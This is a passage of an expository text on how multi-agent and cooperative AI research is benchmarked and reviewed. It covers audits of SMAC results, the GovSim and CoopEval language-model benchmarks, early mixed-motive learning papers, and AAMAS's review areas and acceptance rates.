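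An agent's partner can matter in common-payoff tasks too. The two warehouse robots that learned opposite habits would each have done perfectly with a partner from its own training run. SMAC papers normally test agents with the teammates they trained with, so the win rates don't measure how well agents do with unfamiliar teammates.

### What the audits found

Gorsane and colleagues examined how researchers tested their methods in 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, accepted at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAMAS and other conferences between 2016 and 2022. SMAC and MPE were the dominant benchmarks, and many papers used only one environment. A third of the papers gave no proper estimate of uncertainty. About 40% of the 2021 papers had no ablation study (an experiment that removes part of a method to see what it contributes), although this was an improvement on earlier years.

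The audit shows how concentrated research on shared rewards had become, but not whether it had crowded out other work, because Gorsane and colleagues deliberately collected only cooperative papers, which they list as a limitation.

They also compared the results papers reported for QMIX, the most popular method in the collection. On some SMAC maps, the win rates varied greatly. Part of the variation came from differences in benchmark version and training length. But the results still disagreed between papers that matched on both and on every other detail they reported. A new method could therefore appear to beat QMIX because the researchers proposing it had run QMIX badly.

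Authors could also choose which of SMAC's 23 maps to report, since the field had no agreed set for testing. To see how much this mattered, Gorsane and colleagues went back to the data from the original SMAC experiments, which included five training runs of QMIX, VDN and two other methods on each of 14 maps. Across all 14 together, QMIX performed best and learned fastest. They then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection for a published paper. Across these six, QMIX did no better than VDN, and VDN learned faster.

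The probability of improvement, one of the statistics they used, is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another, averaged over the maps. An invented example shows how the choice of maps can change it. Suppose that QMIX always beats VDN on five of the 14 maps, always loses on one, and ties on the other eight. Counting a tie as half a win, its probability of improvement is (5 + 4)/14, or 64%. On a subset of six maps, with one win, one loss and four ties, it is (1 + 2)/6, or 50%, so QMIX loses its lead even though the data are the same. There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, so authors who chose them after seeing the results would have many options.

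A reader of a six-map comparison can't tell how much of the result depends on which maps the researchers chose. The reanalysis does not show that anyone chose maps dishonestly, and researchers also leave maps out to save computing time.

By 2021, SMAC also left little room for improvement. On most of the 14 popular maps that Gorsane and colleagues checked, the best win rate in any paper was at or near 100%, and on the few others it was around 80–90%. They proposed a standard protocol with ten training runs per method, confidence intervals, and a fixed set of maps chosen by a benchmark's designers. They took their statistical tools from single-agent research and argued that these suit the shared-reward setting because there is only one total reward to track. Such a protocol would be harder to write for bargaining.

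Singh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first audit, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. The share of papers that stated how many test runs they used fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and reporting of uncertainty had not really improved. QMIX results still varied from paper to paper except on the easy maps, and SMAC and MPE still dominated. The one encouraging change was that authors were using fewer easy maps.

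This follow-up came too early to test the proposed protocol, which Gorsane and colleagues released in September 2022, when researchers must already have written most of the 29 papers. The follow-up is evidence that bad habits persisted without a change in the rules, but its sample was small.

### New benchmarks, same shared reward

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found a more basic fault in SMAC. Each battle started with the same units in the same places, so a team could often win by memorising what to do. To test this, they trained agents that could see only their own identity and the number of steps since the battle began, and so could learn only a fixed sequence of moves. These agents did worse overall than normal agents, but they did just as well on several maps and failed to learn a good policy on only four. Many papers had therefore reported progress in coordination on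 maps that required little reaction to teammates.

SMACv2 fixed the memorisation problem by randomising the units and starting positions. Ellis and colleagues also added a version in which the first agent to spot an enemy can see it reliably but its teammates may not, so agents have to pass on information through their actions. Leading methods struggled with many of the new scenarios, which gave researchers room to report improvements again.

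*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, AAMAS 2025) tested 11 well-known methods on eight sets of fully cooperative tasks, including kitchens, warehouses and puzzles in which agents have to push a box together. According to its summary, earlier studies had tested ten of the 11 methods on SMAC, and three of them on SMAC alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose methods partly for their success on such benchmarks, so the share tested on SMAC would be lower in the field as a whole. Many methods with record results on SMAC or a football game did worse than standard ones on the new tasks. The researchers also released software for running all the tasks in one framework, and reported training times, which earlier benchmark studies had left out.

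These projects improved the evidence for claims about teamwork, but they still used shared rewards. Researchers built mixed-motive benchmarks in the same period, notably Melting Pot, but the audits and repairs concentrated on common-payoff tasks, where the field had many results to correct.

These problems persist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents or random seed, and recommends reporting more than the team's reward. MPE also remains in use. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested a learning rule designed for single agents on three MPE tasks. The rule scored below MAPPO in 23 of 24 paired comparisons at the end of training. The paper adds that the usual training scores don't distinguish how well an agent has learned from how well its teammates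 have adapted to it, and it uses separate tests to do so.

### GovSim and the shared lake

Language models made mixed-motive experiments much easier to set up, because researchers can describe a situation in ordinary words and give it to any model without training agents from scratch. Researchers were still expected to provide a benchmark. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five language-model agents share a natural resource. The paper appeared at NeurIPS and was partly funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation.

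In the main scenario, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. Starting from a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month (10 tons per agent) without depleting it.

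A small calculation shows the conflict of interest. If everyone catches 10 tons a month, each agent ends the year with 120. If one agent instead takes 20 in the first month, 40 tons are left, which grow to 80. If all five then limit themselves to six tons in the second month, the remaining 50 grow enough to refill the lake. With 10 tons each in the remaining ten months, the greedy agent ends up with 126 tons and the others with 116 each. The greedy agent gains six tons, while the other four lose 16 in total.

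Piatti and colleagues adopted six measures, including survival, total catch, efficiency and equality, because they thought no single number could describe such a game. Even so, the greedy agent in this example would be hard to spot, because the run would count as a full survival with 98% efficiency and 99% equality.

"Cooperate or Collapse" tested 15 models in three scenarios, with five runs of each. Most models used up the shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, almost at once. GPT-4o had the highest survival rate at 53.3% (eight of 15 runs), followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% (seven) and GPT-4-turbo at 40% (six). The order of these three means little, because only one run separates each model from the next. Ranking by average catch would also put GPT-4-turbo above Claude 3 Opus.

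GovSim was more useful for the experiments it made possible. When a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the number of runs that survived fell from eight in 15 to five. Agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22%. When agents were reminded what would happen if everyone took too much, the resource lasted an average of four months longer. Piatti and colleagues connect this with universalization, the moral test "What if everybody does that?" But the reminder also included the exact sustainable amount, so some of the improvement may have come from agents not having to calculate it.

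In each of these runs, all five agents used the same model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) tested groups that mixed models. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4-turbo or of DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake from collapsing for 12 months, while groups of GPT-4o-mini collapsed in the first month. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 therefore had the same survival score, but their results differed sharply when GPT-4o-mini took one of the five places. The DeepSeek-V3 group still survived in every run, while the GPT-4-turbo group lasted an average of only 3.7 months.

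The story used to frame the task also affected the results. Curvo and colleagues wrote a mathematically equivalent version in which housemates have to remove rubbish instead of catching fish, and most models that had failed the fishing version succeeded. The researchers suggest that models may respond more strongly to losses than to gains, or may have learned from human writing that people take turns with chores. Either explanation would make it risky to treat a GovSim score as a general measure of cooperation.

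### Testing laws, contracts and reputations

Later benchmarks test institutions, one of the four parts of the 2020 agenda. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a fishing community write laws as short computer programs, test them in a simulation, and vote on them. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round to survive. Rehm ran eight models five times each and counted a run as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved.

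With plenty of fish, success rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This is only suggestive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, laws made almost no difference, with one success in 40 runs compared with none.

Agents often proposed laws that would expel a member and save the rest, but usually voted them down. Rehm took one such law from a run and varied when it would take effect. The law got 8% of the votes when the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when the expulsion would come later. A researcher could not have found this by comparing survival rates, and it would be difficult to derive from theory.

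Two further changes, longer reasoning by the models and savings for the community, each raised success in the poor lake to 27.5%, or 11 runs in 40. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had expelled someone, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with savings kept all five members. The headline score is the same for both because it doesn't count expelled members as dead or missing. Whether the two results are equally good depends on whose welfare counts, which a benchmark's designer has to decide before anyone can compare models.

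*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at ICML, compared four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. Players may meet the same partner repeatedly, meet new partners whose past behaviour they can see, hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, or sign a contract under which they pay each other for particular actions. The study put six models through four social dilemmas in every possible combination, with each model told to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

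In the table below, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replace the others.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' histories | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, own history only | 32% | not tested |
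| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The paper also proves that each of the four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputations include partners' histories. The proof does not show how well real models would cooperate under each arrangement. In the experiment, a contract recovered more than three times as much of the possible gain as the fuller kind of reputation. The paper is an example of mixed-motive research that met the expectations of a machine learning conference by combining a theorem with a large comparison.

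Tewolde and colleagues write that games like these have "no independent metric" for scoring an agent, only its performance relative to a population. They report three measures and show that the choice between them can greatly change a model's ranking. When players shared a public good under contracts, the model Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in an even mix of models, but it was second from last after the weaker models had lost ground.

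Other mixed-motive papers have appeared at machine learning conferences besides GovSim and CoopEval. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) cites an ICML paper on gossip among self-interested agents, a paper on free-riding from the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, and the results of the Concordia contest, which NeurIPS published in its datasets and benchmarks track, where a new test can itself be the contribution. These examples show that mixed-motive papers can get into the main conferences, but not that they have the same chance as other papers, since the rejected ones are missing.

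### The same behaviour for different reasons

A high cooperation rate does not always indicate skill. In a test reported in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in about 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown one past round, but only 25% when shown 80. Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models stayed at almost exactly 100% throughout. They might have correctly predicted that cooperation would benefit them, or they might cooperate whatever happens.

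*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests whether language-model agents adjust their cooperation to the other players' behaviour. The agents could contribute to a common fund to prevent a loss to the whole group. In some games, the researchers replaced the other players with scripted ones whose behaviour made every contribution useless. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. An ordinary benchmark would have given the models credit for these contributions.

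Even an agent that responds to incentives may have one of several motives. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, give the example of an agent that helps a copy of itself. It may care about the group for its own sake, or it may help only because the copy has the same goals. A researcher can test this by making the two copies' rewards conflict. An agent that cares about the group should keep helping, while one that helped only because of the shared goals should stop. Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several such experiments, because each depends on assumptions about how the change affects the agent. They also found that current models' behaviour could shift dramatically when the task was described differently, which limits what any single test can predict.

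This kind of study produces an explanation, which is harder to rank than a win rate. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of 20 mixed-motive environments for reinforcement learning, tries to provide both explanations and rankings. Researchers can rank methods by reward and also record how a trained agent reacts when a partner becomes less cooperative or breaks a pattern. Two methods with almost the same average reward may produce agents that react very differently to exploitation.

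### Replication and the price of entry

Most of these criticisms were possible only because researchers had used the same benchmarks. If researchers had designed a new battle for every paper, nobody could have noticed that QMIX's results varied so much. The SMAC team also published its raw data, which allowed Gorsane and colleagues to show how fragile one of the team's conclusions was. This is a strong argument for shared benchmarks, and it applies at least as much to mixed-motive research, where small differences in the rules or partners can reverse a result.

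Benchmarks also help newcomers. Curvo and three fellow students at the University of Amsterdam repeated part of a NeurIPS paper by a team from several major institutions, using about 70 hours of computing time and paying the model providers' fees themselves. Every model they retested passed or failed the standard fishing test as it had in the original. They had to repair outdated software first, used only three runs per setting, and left out the Claude models because of the cost. They still contributed a new finding about mixed groups, and they didn't have to design a game or persuade readers that it was worth studying.

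SMAC is one of the most computationally demanding environments in its field, and the ten training runs that Gorsane and colleagues recommend would put a full comparison out of reach for some university groups. Comparisons in mixed-motive research can also require a lot of computing, because the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of methods. Papers on language-model agents often don't report what their experiments cost. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi (2026) read eight well-known papers that introduced benchmarks for agents and found that none disclosed the cost of running the models. Their average disclosure score was 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. Moghadasi did the scoring alone in one pass, so the exact figures are uncertain.

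Familiar benchmarks can also draw research on groups of language models away from cooperation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of methods for training such groups, found that papers often report improvements on tests designed for a single agent. These tests are convenient for a conference paper because they have well-known baselines and one correct answer per question, but they measure only whether the group completed the task. If a team of five agents beats one agent, the score doesn't show whether the team shared information well or just used more computing power.

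## AAMAS and the divide over language-model agents

Researchers were studying how groups of programs share information, divide up work and bargain long before anyone built such groups out of language models. Their main conference, AAMAS, first met in Bologna in 2002. According to the *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) from IFAAMAS, the non-profit foundation behind AAMAS, it was formed by merging three earlier meetings: a conference on autonomous agents, another on multi-agent systems, and a workshop on the theories, architectures and languages behind agent programs. The merged conference has had to judge theorems about auctions alongside robots, programming tools and simulated societies, which it does by sending them to different reviewers.

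### Eleven areas, one list of criteria

Authors who submitted to AAMAS in 2026 had to choose one of eleven areas, each with its own chairs. The game theory area had nine chairs and was open to purely theoretical work on subjects such as bargaining and voting. The simulation area had three, and its topics included validation, which means checking that a simulated society behaves enough like a real one. The engineering area was open to papers on learning agents "provided the focus remains on engineering challenges and solutions". A paper proving a theorem about contracts and a paper simulating a fishing village could therefore go to reviewers with quite different training.

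AAMAS reviewers in every area use the same criteria: originality, significance, soundness, reproducibility, clarity, relevance, quality of presentation, and "understanding and appropriate referencing of the state of the art". The list doesn't include experiments or beating earlier methods. The last criterion gives reviewers grounds to mark down a paper on negotiating agents that ignores decades of research on negotiation. AAMAS's *Call* (2026) for the following year's conference has the same list.

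The system works best for papers that clearly belong in one area. A paper on bargaining between language-model agents could go to game theory, learning, norms and institutions (which also covers negotiation), or a new area for generative and agentic AI. The author's choice may determine whether reviewers look for an equilibrium, a learning curve or an account of social rules. Chairs can move a paper that seems in the wrong area.

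AAMAS accepted 338 full papers in 2026, about a quarter of the 1,359 it reviewed, and another 193 as two-page extended abstracts. IFAAMAS gives approximate figures for each area:

| Area | Submissions | Full papers | Full papers or extended abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and adaptation | 385 | 18% | 28% |
| Game theory and economics | 285 | 24% | 38% |
| Generative and agentic AI | 191 | 18% | 31% |
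| Search, planning and scheduling | 158 | 28% | 41% |
| Engineering | 110 | 22% | 34% |
| Representation and reasoning | 97 | 29% | 43% |
| Simulation of societies | 77 | 26% | 36% |
| Robotics and control | 74 | 20% | 35% |
| Human-agent interaction | 59 | 14% | 27% |
| Coordination, institutions, norms and ethics | 53 | 25% | 38% |
| Innovative applications | 52 | 27% | 38% |

Submissions across the areas add up to 1,541, probably because they include papers that authors withdrew or that the organisers rejected without review. The overall acceptance rate for full papers is 22% of that larger total, so game theory and the logic-heavy area of representation and reasoning were both slightly above average. AAMAS publishes pure theory about cooperation, such as a 2021 paper on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that can't leave any player worse off. But each area mixes proofs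 with experiments, so the table is only modest evidence that reviewers judge proofs fairly.

Two years earlier, the areas were different and their acceptance rates varied much more. IFAAMAS's *Proceedings of the 23rd International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* (2024) gives full-paper acceptance rates of 39% for social choice and cooperative game theory and 4% for coordination, institutions, norms and ethics. The second area is the closest match to the "institutions" part of the 2020 agenda, but its low rate is weak evidence that cooperative AI fared badly, because 4% of 21 submissions is about one paper. If each submission had had the conference's overall 20% chance of acceptance, an area of that size would get one acceptance or none about 6% of the time. This was also the lowest rate among eleven areas, so chance could explain it. By 2026 the area had more than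 twice as many submissions and an above-average acceptance rate.

Researchers on norms and institutions also have their own workshop series, COINE, which has met 29 times since 2006, 18 of those times alongside AAMAS. IFAAMAS doesn't let anyone serve as an area chair or senior committee member for more than two years in a row, which limits how long one person can shape an area's expectations.

### What question does multi-agent learning answer?

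Reviewers who share a list of criteria can still disagree about what a paper should achieve. Researchers who studied learning agents debated this publicly in the 2000s. The debate began at a NeurIPS workshop in 2002 and moved to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which published an article and replies to it together in 2007.

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that papers often left their goals unstated, which made results hard to compare. They also noted that a popular family of methods extending Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much each action is worth, had done well in games of pure conflict and in common-payoff games, but less well in "general-sum" games, the broad class that includes mixed-motive ones. The limits of the methods then available may help explain the shortage of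 mixed-motive research, independently of reviewers.

A small game illustrates why learning is harder when other agents learn too. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player one point more than Up. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive column player will learn to choose Left, and the row player gets 2 while the column player gets 1. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the column player will learn to choose Right, and they get 3 and 2 respectively. Both do better because the row player taught the column player by repeatedly making what looks like the worse choice. Shoham and colleagues concluded that "one cannot separate learning from teaching" in such settings.

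This is a problem for one of the field's standard guarantees. A "no-regret" agent must, over time, earn on average at least as much as any single fixed action would have earned against the moves its partner actually made. Suppose two agents cooperate for 100 rounds of the earlier prisoner's dilemma and earn 100 points each. Defecting against those same 100 moves would have earned 150, so each agent has a regret of 50, or half a point per round. To reduce its regret, an agent has to start defecting. But the calculation leaves out the partner's reaction. Against a partner that copied its last move, an agent that always defected would have earned only 1.5 points in total. A reviewer who insisted on a no-regret proof would therefore favour agents that can't sustain cooperation in this game.

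Shoham and colleagues identified five separate research agendas, each of which needs its own test of success:

| Agenda | Question | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can learning calculate an equilibrium or another property of a game? | Correct answers at a reasonable computing cost |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn around others? | Agreement with observed behaviour |
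| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other? | Mathematical analysis |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should the members of a team learn? | The team's reward and the resources it used |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should an agent learn among others with their own goals? | High reward against a plausible range of opponents |

The last agenda is the closest to mixed-motive research, although high reward for one agent isn't the same as a joint gain. It is also the hardest to test, because researchers have to decide which opponents are plausible. Shoham and Powers had proposed a standard under which an agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, never get much less than the reward it could guarantee itself against any opponent, and do well against copies of itself.

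They also wanted experiments alongside proofs, because many algorithms that satisfy a formal standard fail in practice, and some that work in practice don't satisfy the standard. *A General Criterion and an Algorithmic Framework for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2007), by Powers, Shoham and another colleague, provided both. Doing so requires more work from authors than providing either alone, and a nine-page conference paper has little room for both.

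Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that all this leaned too heavily on game theory. In robot football, Stone's example, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes 10 decisions a second with incomplete information. Although football can be described as a mathematical game, doing so doesn't help anyone build a good team, because no known method could find an equilibrium. Stone had worked on smaller questions, such as how a player can learn where to pass, and worried that a list of agendas in game-theoretic terms would marginalize such work.

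Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, were mainly interested in predicting how people play. They saw little value in the normative agenda because it assumes that learning rules start out in equilibrium, while economists want to know whether and why play would ever reach equilibrium. They also showed that in a large population whose members meet at random, an agent that teaches its partner is unlikely to meet that partner again soon, so short-sighted play is close to optimal. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, added that models with no foresight predict human learning surprisingly well in some settings.

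Other replies accepted much of the analysis but not its neat categories. Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, compared the field to a lamb stew in which every ingredient has taken on the flavour of the rest. They described a study of two kinds of auction in which traders could adopt either an automated bidding strategy or one that imitates people. The traders began evenly split between the strategies. They all ended up using the automated one when the auction matched buyers and sellers at set times, and the human-like one when trades could happen at any moment. The study is hard to assign to one agenda because it calculated equilibria but also gave a designer information for choosing between the two kinds of auction.

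Gordon (2007) proposed designing learning methods that, against a wide range of opponents, settle on equilibria better for everyone than the alternatives. Cooperative AI researchers later called for something similar. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, pointed out that direct algorithms can often calculate an equilibrium faster than learning can.

The exchange didn't settle the question. A year later, *A comprehensive survey of multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) still called the formal statement of the learning goal a central issue in the field. Shoham and colleagues had left out Nash-Q and Correlated-Q, two methods for general-sum games, partly because the results were "less satisfactory", but in 2026 the papers that introduced these methods won IFAAMAS awards for their influence.

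AAMAS's areas roughly separate some of these agendas. Work that calculates equilibria fits the game theory area, and models of how people behave fit the simulation area. But methods for teams and methods for self-interested agents both belong in the learning area, where the same reviewers may judge them. A reviewer used to ranking teams by reward could easily ask for a similar ranking from a paper whose agents have different goals.

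### Two early papers on mixed motives

Two of the best-known early papers on deep learning in mixed-motive games appeared at AAMAS, in 2017 and 2018.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in small video games and treated cooperation as a property of an agent's whole learned behaviour. They did this because the prisoner's dilemma reduces cooperation to a choice between two actions, whereas in real life it is a way of behaving over many steps that an agent has to learn.

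In one game, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Shooting earns nothing directly but leaves more apples for the shooter. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful but learned to shoot when apples were scarce. In the other game, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in the apple game but more cooperative in the wolf game, probably because the harder skill to learn was shooting in the first and hunting together in the second.

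To check that a game really was a dilemma, Leibo and colleagues played cooperative and uncooperative trained agents against each other and recorded the average payoffs. Call these R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for a lone cooperator and T for a lone defector. The game qualifies if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation worth having. The last gives an agent a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

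Each of these agents treated the other as a fixed part of its environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), by Foerster, Chen and colleagues, introduced an agent that expects its partner to learn. The method, known as LOLA, calculates how the agent's own behavior will affect what its partner learns.

A simplified example shows how it works. Agents A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Cooperating costs an agent 0.5 and gives its partner 1.5. A cooperates with probability a if B has just cooperated and with probability b if B has just defected, while B cooperates with probability q in every round. In the long run, their average payoffs per round are

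A's payoff = 1.5q − 0.5[aq + b(1 − q)]

B's payoff = 1.5[aq + b(1 − q)] − 0.5q.

An ordinary learner in A's position treats q as fixed. Raising a or b then only lowers its payoff, so it learns to defect. But B's payoff rises with q at a rate of 1.5(a − b) − 0.5, so B will learn to cooperate more if A is sufficiently more generous after cooperation than after defection (a − b above one third). A LOLA agent looks one step ahead and includes this effect. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, q is 0.2, and B changes q by 0.1 times the rate at which its own payoff rises. For an ordinary learner, A's payoff falls at a rate of 0.1 as a increases and 0.4 as b increases, so it lowers both. For a LOLA agent, the payoff rises at a rate of 0.15 with a and falls at 0.65 with b, so it raises a and lowers b, rewarding cooperation more and punishing defection more.

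Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents usually learned something close to the copier strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and cooperated, while two ordinary learners defected. In their tournament against other learning methods, LOLA also had the highest average return in that game. An obvious flaw in the method is that each LOLA agent assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

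These papers show that AAMAS reviewers accepted mixed-motive work with deep learning early on, including work from a leading company laboratory. We can't know whether the main machine learning conferences had rejected this work, or would have, without the authors' submission histories. There is evidence that they were open to it, since NeurIPS published a study by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues of agents sharing a common resource in 2017, the same year as the apple game, and ICLR published an improved variant of LOLA in 2019. Authors may have chosen AAMAS because its readers already knew the prisoner's dilemma and didn't need persuading that it mattered.

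### The charge of reinventing the wheel

Language models brought many new researchers to multi-agent systems, most of them from machine learning. Some of the field's established leaders think the newcomers adopted its vocabulary without using its results.

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) is the fullest statement of this view. Its co-authors include Michael Wooldridge, whose work in the 1990s helped define what an intelligent agent is. La Malfa and colleagues published it as a position paper at NeurIPS, where the people they criticised were more likely to see it than at AAMAS.

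By the traditional definition, an intelligent agent responds to its surroundings, takes the initiative, and competes or cooperates with other agents. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models do the first two but object to how they are said to do the third. Developers train a model by itself to answer a user, then assign roles to several copies through prompts, and a central program passes messages between them. The copies often serve a single objective, such as accuracy, and some of these systems are little more than a majority vote. In cooperation research, such a system is a common-payoff setting at most.

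They make a similar point about timing and language. Real agents act at their own pace, so one may receive new data before it has finished processing the last batch. Researchers in concurrent systems have studied this problem since the 1990s, but most language-model systems avoid it by making agents take turns or work in parallel without interacting. Language-model agents also communicate in ordinary language, in which "a car is coming" could be information or a warning to get out of the way. Older agent languages avoid this ambiguity by labeling each message with its purpose, such as a statement or a request.

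Three surveys of the literature support the argument. In the largest, La Malfa and colleagues classified the agents' environments in about 110 papers on benchmarks and evaluation, published from 2023 to April 2025. Most environments were deterministic, changed in discrete steps, and were only partly visible to each agent. The vast majority represented the world as text. A search for work that used or discussed agents acting at their own pace found 22 papers, while one online list of the literature had more than 1,400 entries. Of more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour (group behaviour that the members don't show alone), only a few defined a clear way to measure it.

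These figures describe the systems, which addresses only part of the criticism. The 110-paper review didn't count how often authors cited earlier multi-agent research or test whether those who ignored it got worse results. It also drew on one online list and favoured popular papers. Counting citations would be easy. A better test would be to give the same task to two groups of language models, one using an established coordination method and the other an improvised one, and compare the results.

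La Malfa and colleagues set out several replies to their own position. The most persuasive is that a central program is enough for what most developers want. A company that uses five agents to write software owns all five and can tell them what to do. It doesn't need agents that negotiate, and training them to do so would add expense and new ways to fail. The same reply applies to timing, since having agents take turns is slow but easy to check.

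This answer works well for teams with one owner, but not for agents with different owners. Two companies' purchasing agents can't both take orders from one company's program, and neither owner wants its agent to maximise their combined payoff. The older research on negotiation, commitments and reputation addresses this problem. The criticism is therefore strongest for mixed-motive settings, which are a small part of the work being criticised.

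Another reply is that models will improve. Several of the complaints concern hallucinations, unreliable memory and poor guesses about what others believe, and the evidence for them comes from models in use by early 2025. Those complaints will become outdated sooner than the ones about design, because even a better model isn't bargaining with anyone in a system with one objective and a central controller.

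La Malfa and colleagues are less convincing on language. They argue that ordinary language makes large systems expensive and that the known remedies don't transfer between tasks. One method cut the text that agents exchange by 28–73%, but had to work out again for each task which agents should talk to each other. But La Malfa and colleagues underrate the advantage of a language that two agents can use without their designers first agreeing on a format. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, credit ordinary language with this kind of flexibility while warning about the same ambiguities. Labelling messages would show when an agent has made a promise, but wouldn't ensure that the agent keeps it.

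Botti (2025) makes the wider complaint in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, arguing that "agentic AI" is often a buzzword for what the field has long called agents, and that developers should use its existing work on negotiation, trust and virtual organisations "so as not to end up reinventing the wheel". Bădică and colleagues agree, but they cite both Botti and La Malfa and colleagues, so their paper is a sign that the opinion is spreading and adds little independent evidence for it. They also point out that a traditional agent has explicit beliefs and rules that its designer can inspect and edit, while a language model's knowledge is spread through its network. Some older results assume explicit beliefs and rules, so they may not apply to language-model agents.

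All of these critics have a stake, since they come from the field whose work they want others to cite. Some newer research on cooperation does use that work. CoopEval, for example, tested language models under arrangements that game theorists had studied long before.

### How AAMAS responded

AAMAS opened an area for generative and agentic AI in 2026. The organisers explained that language models had brought autonomous agents to the centre of attention, and they adopted the term "agentic AI", which Botti considers a buzzword. The area's topics include training groups of language models together, evaluating them, and "cooperation and coordination of generative agents". Its four chairs included Karl Tuyls, who co-wrote the reply about the lamb stew, and Kate Larson, a co-author of the 2020 cooperative AI agenda.

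The language-model area received 191 submissions in its first year, about 12% of the total, making it the third largest. AAMAS accepted 18% of them as full papers, compared with 22% across all areas. With so few submissions, the gap could easily be chance, and the established learning area also had an 18% rate. These figures are not evidence that AAMAS reviewers were especially hard on language models. The best paper award went to a paper on guidelines for teams of people and language-model agents, and Wooldridge gave a keynote on rethinking multi-agent systems in the era of language models.

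The 191 papers don't include all the work on language models, because other areas covered it too. The simulation area's topics included simulations with language models, and the norms area's included the ethical problems of using them for cooperation. This overlap should help keep the two communities in contact. Without it, a separate area could have let language-model researchers review each other at AAMAS much as they do at NeurIPS, with no specialist in negotiation seeing their papers.

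AAMAS grew quickly over the same period, from 847 reviewed papers in 2024 to 1,359 in 2026. That is an increase of 512, so the new area can account for at most 37% of the growth. Attendance also reached a record of more than 950 in 2026, according to AAMAS (2026). To find out whether the area attracted newcomers or just gave regular authors a new label, someone would have to check where its authors had published before.

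In a second change in 2026, aimed at people who publish elsewhere, AAMAS ran a pilot scheme for papers from workshops at other AI conferences. The papers went through the usual review, but members of a workshop's committee could bid to review papers from their own workshop. A paper could therefore get reviewers who already understood its kind of evidence, though they might also be too lenient. AAMAS's *Workshop Outreach Pipeline* extends the scheme to 2027, with workshops from AAAI, IJCAI, ICML, NeurIPS and the European AI conference ECAI. It calls the pilot successful but gives no figures for submissions or acceptances.

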